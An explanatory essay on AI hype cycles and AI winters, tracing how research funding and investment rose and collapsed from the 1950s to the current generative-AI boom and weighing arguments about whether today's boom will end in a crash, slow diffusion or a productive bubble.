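# AI hype cycles and what happens to research funding and jobs when expectations collapse

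## What hype, bubbles and AI winters are

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing in which researchers try to make machines do tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as translating a text, diagnosing an illness or proving a theorem. Public enthusiasm for it has risen and fallen several times since the 1950s. Writers describing these swings often use "hype", "bubble", "hype cycle" and "AI winter" as if they meant the same thing.

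Hype means public claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to take over every human function in an organisation. The historian Thomas Haigh cites this forecast as a spectacular miss in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), but he also points out that overconfident forecasts from the same era about computer graphics and databases eventually came true. So a claim that turns out to be right was still hype if nobody had good grounds for it when it was made.

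A bubble is a rise in prices and investment beyond what later income can justify. It is hard to identify at the time because that income has not yet arrived. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator (2026) uses the economist Hyman Minsky's account of how bubbles usually develop. A new development changes what investors think they can earn, which Minsky called "displacement". A boom follows, then euphoria, and then cautious investors take their profits and the rest panic. Minsky was describing financial assets, but Senator thinks technologies can follow the same course.

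The hype cycle is a chart that the consultancy Gartner draws for different fields of technology. Its line climbs from an "innovation trigger" to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment", and then rises more slowly along a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". The vertical axis measures expectations, according to the explanation accompanying Gartner's *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), the Chinese edition of its chart for AI. Technologies often take three to five years to complete the cycle, and some drop out before the end. Whether real technologies follow this course is a separate question. The chart is also ambiguous, because its line plots only expectations, while Gartner's description of the trough includes failed trials, suppliers going out of business and investors who stay only on certain conditions. A reader could easily conclude that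 all of these happen together.

An AI winter is a lasting fall in funding for AI research and interest in it. Researchers were using the phrase, a play on "nuclear winter", by 1984, in the middle of a boom. That year, Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel at the main American AI conference by describing a worst case. In the panel's transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), he imagines the big military AI programme collapsing, every startup failing, the large companies losing interest, and researchers unable to get money for anything connected with AI. He did not expect any of this to happen, even in a milder form.

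In his scenario, everybody hurriedly renames their projects. Senator describes the same habit as a mark of past winters, when proposals used "decision support" or "optimization" instead of "AI". Renaming makes a winter harder to measure, because a count of papers or grants with "AI" in the title falls even if the work goes on.

### The technologies and the dates

Symbolic AI consists of programs that manipulate symbols according to hand-written rules of logic. It dominated the field from the 1960s to the 1980s. An expert system is a symbolic program for one narrow task, such as diagnosing blood infections. It applies rules that its builders worked out by interviewing human specialists.

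A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units rather than such rules. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers of units, and today's chatbots are built on it.

American agencies funded research on machine translation in the 1950s and 1960s, until a critical report in 1966 ended the funding. Many accounts describe the years from about 1974 to 1980 as a first AI winter, though Haigh denies that there was one. Expert systems brought a boom in the 1980s, which collapsed towards the end of the decade. In another column, Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh describes a two-decade slump after the collapse, whereas Senator dates the end of the winter to the mid-1990s. Attendance at AI conferences better fits the longer estimate. Haigh found in Communications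 of the ACM's *Between the Booms* that it fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. Deep learning took off with a breakthrough in computer vision in 2012. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, followed in 2017, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 set off the present boom in chatbots.

### Expectations, money and use

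When people say that a boom has collapsed, they tend not to distinguish between expectations, money and use. Expectations are what people believe a technology will do. Money is what governments, companies and investors put into it. Use is what people and organisations do with it, including what they buy in order to use it. The three influence each other, since investors put in money based on the use they expect, but any one of them can fall while another stays steady.

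Enthusiasm for generative AI, which produces text and images, cooled somewhat in 2025, but investment kept growing. Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* puts the technology past the peak and in the trough, and in October 2025 Gartner observed that attention was shifting to groundwork such as preparing data. Yet global corporate investment in AI more than doubled that year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and private investment in generative AI more than tripled. The placement on the curve is much less certain than the investment figures. Senator, writing soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, thought generative AI was only just approaching the peak.

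Many expert systems stayed in use after investors lost interest in them. By the 1990s nobody wanted to fund startups in the field, as Haigh recounts in his Communications of the ACM column. But the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, cites a 1997 estimate that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use. Others ran unseen inside larger programs, and vendors sold the same basic idea under the name "business logic". There is no matching count from the height of the boom, so the estimate doesn't show whether use shrank.

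The reverse happened to Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. Customers stopped buying them around 1987, once cheaper general-purpose workstations could do the job. US federal funding for AI research rose every year from 1984 to 1988, from $106 million to $274 million, according to the National Research Council. This case is narrower than the other two because customers gave up only one product, and many of them went on running AI software on the cheaper machines.

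Government funding, in particular, tends to lag behind changes in mood. Ron Ohlander, who represented the US defence research agency DARPA on the 1984 panel, told McDermott and colleagues that such funding is hard to start but then likely to continue for a while. Another panellist, Roger Schank, had heard from someone at the agency that it had more money than there were researchers to spend it on. By McDermott's account, the more experienced researchers at the conference were already deeply uneasy.

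The distinction also helps explain who gets hurt. A doctoral student on a government grant depends on an agency's budget and may not be affected by a stock market crash for years. Someone at a startup depends on investors, who can change their minds within months. A programmer who maintains a system a company relies on may keep the job even when both agencies and investors cut funding, though perhaps under a new title.

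### Who pays for AI research

Donors and companies were the first to fund AI research. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field, and companies covered the costs of their own employees. Researchers at IBM and Bell Laboratories did some of the earliest work. IBM's enthusiasm did not last. According to the National Research Council, an internal report around 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI.

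By then the armed forces were paying for much of the rest. The Air Force supported Simon's work with Allen Newell on programs that prove theorems, and the Navy supported the perceptron, the best-known early neural network. In 1962 the Pentagon's research agency, then called ARPA and later DARPA, opened an office for computing. The agency supplied most of the American support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s. Most of its early AI money went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford, without formal competitive review or any promise of specific results. Civilian science agencies contributed less. The National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, made few grants for computing research in the 1950s and 1960s.

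An advantage of this arrangement was that a patient funder with a large budget could build up a discipline from almost nothing. Newell later said that nothing like it "had been in our wildest imaginings". The National Research Council credits DARPA with creating the centres that trained much of the field.

Relying on a few funders left AI research exposed to a single decision. Haigh's Communications of the ACM column on the 1970s calls reliance on a handful of sources "hazardous" and gives machine translation as the example. A few agencies had paid for it, and one damning report was enough to end their support. Such a decision could also have little to do with AI. During the Vietnam War, Congress was concerned about the military's hold on universities and restricted the Pentagon to research of direct military use, so AI researchers had to justify their work again, as did others with Pentagon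 funding.

Haigh also thinks that early AI was unusually vulnerable because it needed costly computers, was concentrated in a few well-connected laboratories and had nothing to sell, so it depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. If he is right, dependence on a few funders makes a fall worse and also rewards the claims that lead to disappointment.

When one funder cuts research spending, another can soften the effect. According to the National Research Council's tables, DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988, but agencies outside the Defense Department raised theirs from $26.5 million to $35 million, so the total barely changed. Applied research lacked this protection, since DARPA alone provided $151 million of the $188 million spent in 1988. Even where total funding held steady, a laboratory that lost a DARPA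 contract did not necessarily get one of the new civilian grants.

The mix of funders is now very different. Stanford HAI estimates that US public spending on AI grants and contracts totalled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, while private investment in the country's AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. The comparison somewhat overstates industry's share of research funding, because investment in a company pays for far more than research. Still, by Stanford HAI's count, companies now produce over 90% of notable AI models, and a few organisations increasingly control the most advanced systems.

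Civilian agencies have replaced the Pentagon as the main source of public AI funding. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Health and Human Services each supplied roughly 40% of federal AI grant money in 2024. The Defense Department still dominated contracts, but contracts are now a small part of the budget, and its overall share works out to about an eighth. In 1988, DARPA alone provided more than two-thirds of federal AI research money, though the 1988 and 2024 figures were counted differently.

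A university researcher today is less exposed than in 1970 to a single general or congressman changing his mind. But the field as a whole depends heavily on the plans of a few companies and their investors. Unlike the early laboratories, these companies have something to sell, and much of the current disagreement is about how much difference this makes.

### Where the views divide

Senator lists three ways a boom can end. In "disillusionment", inflated expectations go unmet and a winter follows. In "realism", enthusiasm fades slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. In "explosion", his term for success, the boom proves justified and the technology transforms the world, as the internet did after some early difficulties.

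People who disagree about which of these lies ahead for AI usually disagree about the past as well. They differ over whether earlier collapses took money from the whole field or mainly from a few famous laboratories whose members later wrote the memoirs, and whether disappointment follows a regular course that ends in recovery or some technologies never come back. There is less argument, and less evidence, about whether people who take their first job in a boom are worse off years later, and whether a loss of funding eliminates only weak ideas or good ones too. About the present boom, people disagree over whether organisations that have tried AI tools will keep them, whether what customers pay can ever cover what companies are spending, and, if it can't, whether the crash would leave behind anything that later researchers and businesses could use.

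## The case that enthusiasm for AI will collapse again

The case for another collapse starts with how researchers and companies raise money. Funders have to decide before results exist, so they pay for promises. Laboratories and firms compete for the same money, and one that promises less than its rivals, or less than it did last time, is likely to lose. Promises therefore grow faster than results, until the gap is too wide to excuse. Because funders talk to each other and watch the same failures, they lose patience at about the same time. Few can tell the good projects from the bad, so they cut funding for both.

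Enthusiasm can collapse without anyone lying. A researcher may sincerely expect to solve a problem in ten years and be wrong, and a funder who knows that applicants exaggerate may still back the boldest proposal in case it works. But a collapse requires both that results fall short of promises and that many funders lose patience at once. Otherwise, particular projects fail and the field carries on.

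### Promises that grow with each proposal

*Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described the process from the researchers' side in an interview for Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI. Moravec said that researchers' first promises to DARPA were much too optimistic and their results fell well short. They felt they couldn't promise less in the next proposal, "so they promised more". Eventually, he said, people at DARPA felt duped and decided to teach some of the researchers a lesson by cutting contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing.

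To see how the trap works, suppose a laboratory promises a speech system that recognises 1,000 words and delivers one that recognises 400. In each later proposal it promises 50% more words than in the last, while its engineers add 200 words per contract.

| Contract (all figures invented) | Words promised | Words delivered | Share of promise delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
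| Second | 1,500 | 600 | 40% |
| Third | 2,250 | 800 | 36% |
| Fourth | 3,375 | 1,000 | 30% |

By the fourth contract, the laboratory has reached its original target, and its system recognises two and a half times as many words as the first one did, but that is less than a third of what the laboratory promised for that contract. A funder who gives up at that point cancels the best work the laboratory has ever done. A rival that honestly offered 600 words in the second round would have lost to the bid for 1,500, though both would have built the same system. If the funder closes the whole programme, honest laboratories in it lose their money too.

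The outcome depends on promises growing by a fixed percentage each time while results grow by a fixed amount. If results also grew by half each time, the laboratory would always deliver 40% of what it promised, and the funder might never see a reason to stop funding it.

Moravec was a researcher, not a DARPA official, and he was recalling events from about two decades earlier. But Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, gave a similar account to Fortune magazine in 1982. He said that when money for AI was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy).

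Winston's remark about hard-to-get money complicates the argument. ARPA had at first funded research without demanding specific results, so a later shortage of money may have at least partly set off the exaggeration. Moravec's spiral would then explain why the shortage got worse but not how it began.

Garvey thinks promises helped attract funding to AI from the start. In 1957 Simon and Newell told a meeting of operations researchers, a group with close military ties, that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected that this was "not scientific writing". In Garvey's account, though, the predictions got the attention of the newly founded ARPA, which funded AI at unprecedented levels for a decade. The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late.

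Garvey also argues that a threat can raise money as well as a promise can. In the early 1980s Edward Feigenbaum, the leading promoter of expert systems, warned Americans that Japan's Fifth Generation project, a $500 million government computing programme, would make Japan the dominant industrial power. DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a billion-dollar programme planned to last a decade. Europe responded with a $1.5 billion programme, so governments were now competing with each other as laboratories had before.

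### The 1984 panel

Drew McDermott used the phrase "AI winter" at the 1984 conference in Austin. According to the transcript by McDermott and colleagues, he said that "some" people already used it, and that someone had asked him whether "nuclear winter" meant cutting off money for nuclear weapons.

He set his worst case five years ahead, in 1989. In it, the Strategic Computing Initiative "collapses miserably" because its self-driving vehicles don't work. The Fifth Generation project gets nowhere, and the Japanese government immediately gives up on computing. Then the startups fail, large firms such as Texas Instruments and the oilfield services company Schlumberger pull out, and research money dries up. Only the first two events start with a technical failure. The rest are decisions by people with money, and the scenario is so bleak because they all leave together. Haigh writes in Communications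 of the ACM that events later followed this scenario closely.

Accounts differ over who sat on the panel. An archived encyclopedia entry, *AI winter*, names Schank and Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as the speakers who warned business that disappointment would follow. The transcript shows Drew McDermott chairing a panel of Schank, the journalist Mitchell Waldrop of Science magazine, Ohlander of DARPA, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University and John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. The published list of authors omits Ohlander. The transcript mentions Minsky only in a story Waldrop told about a seminar both men had attended earlier that week.

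The encyclopedia entry also describes an AI winter as a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders. Schank, however, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and worried about big business instead. Companies such as Xerox, Exxon and Texas Instruments had set up AI groups, but there weren't enough trained researchers to fill them, and many of the recruits had done little more than read a book. Schank warned that when these groups produced less than expected, company presidents would go over the heads of the ARPA officials who understood the field and complain to people around the Secretary of Defense that they had spent millions and got nothing. He thought this could happen even if the technology worked and the people were good, because the work took longer than expected.

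This gives funders a reason to act together, which Moravec's story about one agency does not. Schank also recalled that ten years earlier, when his colleague Eugene Charniak told him he was promising too much, he had replied that he could do it all in ten years. Now he wasn't sure that fifty would be enough. His other fear was that people might stop doing the science because startups and contract work were so much easier than running a laboratory, and that this would bring on the "dark ages" even while the money lasted.

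Most of the other panellists were calmer. John McDermott, who had built the most famous commercial expert system, doubted that disappointed customers would give up on expert systems. He said they might overestimate what the programs could do and how often projects succeeded, or underestimate how much training it took to build the programs and how often finished systems made mistakes. In each case he expected customers to become better informed and carry on, as long as some systems proved useful. An audience member objected that much of the big money was going to companies whose staff had read one book and gone to a tutorial, and that those companies did have high expectations.

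Chandrasekaran predicted an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink and become less fragile. Ohlander expected a shake-out among suppliers but steady government funding. DARPA had cut back its speech research in the 1970s after it seemed to have failed. Ohlander said that the agency had wanted to fund newer work and that most of its AI programme had survived. His account was second-hand, but if it was right, DARPA could become dissatisfied with one project and still support the field.

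### Bold forecasts that no cut followed

Overpromising alone does not seem to be enough to cause a collapse. Muehlhauser's study suggests that the boldest promises did not lead to the worst one. He puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, when several leading researchers expected machines with general human intelligence within decades. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be designing better machines by about 1978, and Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. ARPA kept funding AI research for most of this period.

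The promises of the early 1980s were much narrower. Promoters sold expert systems for particular jobs, and a collection of published forecasts of human-level AI that Muehlhauser examined includes only three made between 1971 and 1992. Yet Haigh, who denies that there was an AI winter in the 1970s, accepts that one followed the 1980s boom.

The famous optimists were not typical either. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 42% thought that machines with adult human intelligence were more than fifty years away. Some of the best-known boasts also look like weaker evidence of optimism on inspection. Minsky denied having told a Life magazine reporter in 1970 that such a machine would exist in three to eight years, and Muehlhauser found enough plain errors in the article to take the denial seriously.

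He did not collect funding figures himself, so his study can't show how closely funding followed enthusiasm. He cites the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who thought the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up in the 1970s and called the decade from 1975 "boomtimes". *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a paper on how language researchers should talk to journalists, reports an explanation that also complicates the link between enthusiasm and funding. The computer scientist James Hendler traced the winter of the 1980s to three conditions, the first of which was a fall in American government funding in the 1970s, before the expert systems boom had begun.

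Someone who expects a collapse can accept all of this and make a narrower claim. Unlike a forecast in a speech, a promise in a proposal has a deadline and an official who must answer for it. Exaggeration makes a field easy to cut, but the timing of the cut depends on something else, such as a new budget rule or a cheaper rival product. I think this claim fits the history better, but it can't tell us when a collapse will come, which makes it very hard to prove wrong.

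### What today's sceptics predict, and by when

Today's sceptics mostly apply the argument to investors, who have replaced governments as AI's main source of money. They also have to account for better results than in earlier cycles. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a February 2025 column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh says that the machine-learning tools of the 2010s exceeded expectations in one application after another, but he predicts that investors' returns will fall short.

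Haigh thinks investors are acting on faith that ever larger language models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities. The name "artificial intelligence" encourages that faith, because people know it from films and will believe things about it that they would question about "large language models". Even if the technology lives up to the hype, he writes, investors "will surely be disappointed". Railways transformed the United States, but European investors had paid for far too many of them. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000, but by the time of the column it had dropped out of the top 50 despite higher sales and profits. Haigh doesn't say when investors will be disappointed. Newer models have far surpassed the ones in his examples of ChatGPT failing at altered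 logic puzzles, but his forecast about investors doesn't depend on those examples.

In his September 2024 paper *Why the AI Hype is another Tech Bubble*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that AI resembles five earlier bubbles, including the dot-com boom and cryptocurrency. He finds that all of them share a potentially disruptive technology, speculation running ahead of reality, new ways of valuing companies, many small investors and weak regulation. PPC Land's *Yale study AI market shows classic tech bubble signs* gives examples of the new valuation methods, such as judging a company by the size of its models or its benchmark scores instead of its earnings. Floridi doesn't dismiss the technology, and DirectIndustry (2024) quotes him comparing it with electricity.

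His comparison would be stronger if it included booms that had these features but didn't burst. It is also little help in predicting when a boom will end, since the episodes on his list lasted from about a year to thirteen years.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, expects the AI boom to unwind once investors understand the models' limits. *The AI bubble is all over now baby* argues that language models can't be reliable because they lack "world models", internal representations of how things work, and that this unreliability limits profits. In *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent*, Marcus (2024) wrote that a financial collapse was likely before the end of that year, but investment kept rising. He added that the technology itself would not disappear.

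Marcus has been more careful since. When asked that October when the bubble would burst, he repeated the old saying that markets can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent (Zuckerman, 2025, *Govern or be governed*). In January 2026, Raw Story's *This 'utter failure' from Trump could 'stun the world' in 2026* reported his suggestion that it might burst that year. By June he was warning that the companies with the largest data centres could end up with small margins, high costs and fierce competition (Ma, 2026, *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*). In August, in *Two ways it might all fall apart* (2026), he still expected a collapse "sooner or later", either suddenly or as "a slow fizzle". A slow fizzle would be hard to tell apart from the gentler ending that Senator calls "realism".

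Other warnings also leave the date open. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) predicts that everyone will bear the costs whenever and however the bubble bursts. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) models mathematically how a technology spreads through a network. In the model, demand follows hype and reputation more than stable needs, and booms and busts generally grow larger with each cycle. A sudden fall in demand could then start a new winter, though public funding for basic research during downturns might soften it. The model shows how such cycles could arise, but it doesn't establish that AI is in one.

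Some people inside the industry also expect heavy losses. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, believes AI will transform the economy. But *AI's double bubble trouble* quotes him as saying that AI is also in a bubble and that "a lot of people will lose a lot of money".

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) puts the danger in particular parts of the market, such as highly valued private developers of AI models, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. It finds much firmer support for the largest listed suppliers of AI infrastructure, which already have large revenues and high margins. It also cites research by Greenwood and colleagues, who found that a sharp rise in a whole industry's share prices made a crash more likely but didn't necessarily mean lower returns on average. An investor who sold after every such rise would therefore also have missed booms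 that kept going.

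## The cases that it will last, or that a collapse would leave something useful

Some booms do keep going. Real Investment Advice's *AI Bubble* quotes Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, as denying that AI is in a bubble "by any imagination". Other optimists don't go that far. Some expect AI to spread slowly whatever happens to share prices, and some expect a crash but think it would leave something useful.

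### The systems now work

The argument that the boom will last goes roughly like this:

1. Earlier booms ended because the systems couldn't do what researchers had promised.
2. Today's systems already do much of it.
3. They are still improving, and AI now does part of the work of improving them.
4. Customers pay for the results, and their money buys the computing power for the next improvement.

If all of this is true, funders have little reason to lose patience. The claim about customers comes from *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026), which describes a "flywheel" in which revenue pays for computing power. When Todd wrote, the leading companies' revenue was growing at an annual rate of about eightfold.

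Simon and Newell's 1957 promise that a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem now looks modest. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, as The Quantum Insider reported.

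The pace has increased too. In November 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after studying the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic withheld much of the most informative evidence from the published version, saying it could help rivals.

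AI also has far more users than in any earlier boom. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 100 million for ChatGPT in 2023. In the 1980s, vendors sold expert systems to companies, a few hundred or thousand at a time, so one bad year among corporate buyers could do much more damage than it could now.

AI agents have a weaker record on work where it is hard to check whether an answer is right. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, but their results are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures, in which its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers,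 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist's published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. METR's estimate of faster progress also covers only well-specified tasks.

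Even so, funders seem unlikely to decide that the technology doesn't work, as they did about machine translation in 1966. But a collapse could happen even if it does work. Lisp machines worked well, and customers still dropped them for cheaper computers. Todd himself expects that if the price of AI and its value to customers diverge, the price will be the lower of the two, because free models compete so fiercely. That would be good for users but leave less money for the flywheel.

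Expectations have risen along with the results. Anthropic has published scenarios in which the economy grows by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year. Broadband internet added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). AI could have twice the effect of broadband and still badly disappoint an investor who had counted on 15.4% growth.

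### A slow spread, like electricity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people pay too much attention to what the models can do. In April 2025 they set out their alternative in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which also transformed society. Their argument about speed has four steps:

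1. A new AI method affects the economy only after companies build products on it, people start using them, and organisations change how they work.
2. Each of these stages has its own speed limit.
3. The later limits come mostly from habits, laws and institutions, so a better model doesn't remove them.
4. Large economic effects therefore take decades, even if the models improve quickly.

They use "diffusion" for the last and slowest stage. *Lab vs. Life* describes it as changes to processes, organisational structures, laws and norms.

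Electricity is their favourite example. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all its machines through belts and shafts. Replacing the engine with an electric motor didn't change much. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and reorganised the building and production around the flow of work. *In Search of the AI Bubble’s Economic Fundamentals* (Janeway, 2025) dates Edison's first power station to 1882 and the resulting revolution in manufacturing productivity to the 1930s.

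If this is right, neither a disappointing model nor an impressive one is much evidence of where the boom is going. Interest in the essay rose after many people found GPT-5 disappointing in 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor told their new readers that they had misunderstood it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) predicts slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so the mathematical proofs of 2026 don't refute that prediction.

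Some evidence suggests that AI use is shallower than the headline numbers imply. According to Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology*, 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but much of that use was for tasks such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

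Radiology shows that workers can adopt a technology that many people expected to replace them. Prospect magazine reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models and has hired 55% more radiologists. National statistics are consistent with this so far. American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, but Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, prefers a measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. That measure rose 0.2% over the year.

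All of these figures are from 2025 or earlier, and later events have weakened parts of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed a well-known chart of ChatGPT's first two months because the number of users only doubled over the following year, from 100 million to 200 million. That number has since grown about sixfold. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that some of the essay's predictions have already failed. ChatGPT's growth shows that getting people to try it is no longer the main obstacle, though Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a count of users doesn't show what people use it for.

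Kapoor and colleagues make a larger concession in a footnote to their guide, where they admit that their thesis might be wrong and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself without much human help. METR's finding that AI already speeds up AI research makes that possibility harder to dismiss. Kapoor and colleagues now say they take it seriously and have founded a research organisation that will, among other things, test for it. They still expect organisations to change slowly, and a hospital's lawyers would indeed have to review a model that can design its own successor, as they would any other product.

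Even if use grows slowly and steadily, the investment behind it can still collapse. A company that borrows to build a data centre this year has to repay the loan long before its customers have spent twenty years rearranging their work. Investors in electricity faced a crash too. Samuel Insull built a utility empire in the 1920s that collapsed in 1932, costing investors more than $2 billion, or nearly $50 billion at today's prices. Kshirsagar describes the collapse in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* and notes that the power stations kept running for decades.

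### Bubbles that pay for something useful

The economic historian Carlota Perez thinks crashes like Insull's are part of how economies adopt new technologies. She counts five technological revolutions, from the industrial revolution, which began in the 1770s, to computing, which began in the 1970s. Each lasts 50 to 60 years and has two halves, according to Technology Magazine's *What Is Carlota Perez’s Deployment Framework?* (2026). During the "installation period", speculators pay for new infrastructure and a bubble forms. A crash then forces governments to regulate finance and direct money towards practical uses. In the "deployment period" that follows, the technology spreads through the whole economy and growth becomes steadier.

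William Janeway, an economist and venture investor, uses the term "productive bubbles" for those that leave such infrastructure behind. His argument, much of which Perez shares, runs as follows:

1. Nobody can know in advance what a new kind of infrastructure will earn, so careful investors won't pay for enough of it.
2. In a bubble, speculators pay anyway, years before anyone has found the best uses for it.
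3. The companies that built it go bust, but the infrastructure survives and new owners take over.
4. Other businesses then find uses for it, and much of the gain goes to them and their customers.

Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber offer another defence of bubbles in their book *Boom* (2024). Large projects need many people to make risky investments at the same time, and shared excitement persuades them to do it. For instance, a power company is unlikely to build for data centres that nobody plans to open, and nobody will plan data centres without power. *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) explains similar investment without relying on excitement. A large company may think that falling behind would destroy it, while overspending would only cost it money. Each company therefore spends heavily, even if all of them can see that the total is too high.

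Janeway thinks some bubbles are worth having, depending on whether the thing investors are buying could raise productivity and whether they are buying it with borrowed money. The American housing bubble of 2004 to 2007 failed on both counts, and a global financial crisis followed. Investors in the technology bubble of the late 1990s mostly bought shares, so the wider damage was fairly modest when it burst. How much of the present boom is funded by borrowing therefore matters a great deal to his argument.

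#### Railways

Price of Thinking's *The boom* gives the usual moral that Britain's railway mania of the 1840s ruined thousands of shareholders but left the country with railways. In the United States, construction of the first railway began in 1828. Janeway considers mail-order shopping the railway's "killer app", the use that showed what it was really for, and that began only in 1872, when Montgomery Ward opened.

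A financial panic followed in 1873. Bankers reorganised and merged bankrupt lines until, by the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track. But railways laid in the 1880s were still worth running in the 1920s. Kshirsagar gives the example of Iowa farmers who paid the railway to carry their grain to Chicago. Access to a larger market made it worthwhile for them to buy machinery and specialise, and they kept most of the gain because the railway charged by weight and distance.

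#### Telecom fibre

In the late 1990s, companies such as Global Crossing spent tens of billions of dollars laying fibre-optic cable for the internet. Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, and the shares of Corning, the main supplier of fibre, lost 97% of their value between 2000 and 2002, according to *The Data Center Bubble* (2025). WorldCom's 2002 bankruptcy was the largest in American history up to then. Across the industry, investors lost hundreds of billions of dollars.

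Much of the cable lay "dark", carrying no data. One company, Level 3, bought the assets of several bankrupt rivals. Creative Strategies' *The AI Bubble Question* claims that fibre which seemed wildly excessive in 2001 was in full use by 2010. By then it was carrying online video and cloud computing, and much of it is still in service.

| Boom | What investors lost | Life of the main asset | Later use |
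|---|---|---|---|
| US railways, 19th century | Many lines went bankrupt | About 40 years or more for track | Mail-order shopping and more productive farms |
| US electricity, 1920s | Over $2 billion in Insull's companies | 40 to 50 years for power stations | Reorganised factories |
| Telecom fibre, 1990s | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Decades | Video, online shops and cloud computing |

These cases show that a crash needn't destroy what a boom built, but they are much weaker evidence that the bubble was necessary. To show that, Janeway would need to compare the railways with a slower programme that built fewer useless lines, and no such comparison exists for the same country at the same time. He also describes the leftovers differently as his essay goes on. Early on, he says nobody tore up the tracks or dug up the cables, but near the end he warns that data centres could become "stranded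 assets", like the unused tracks and dark fibre of earlier bubbles.

The choice of cases also matters. The historian Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, complains that people anxious about the present tend to choose historical comparisons with reassuring endings, even if they don't state the ending. Railways and fibre are the obvious choices for AI because people know they turned out to be useful.

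Perez's own view of AI makes her theory harder to apply to it. Perez (2024), *What Is AI's Place in History?*, treats AI as a late development within the computing revolution, much as plastics were within the age of mass production. If so, AI doesn't have to go through its own installation period and crash. Yet other people use her theory to predict such a crash, judging by the headline of The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025).

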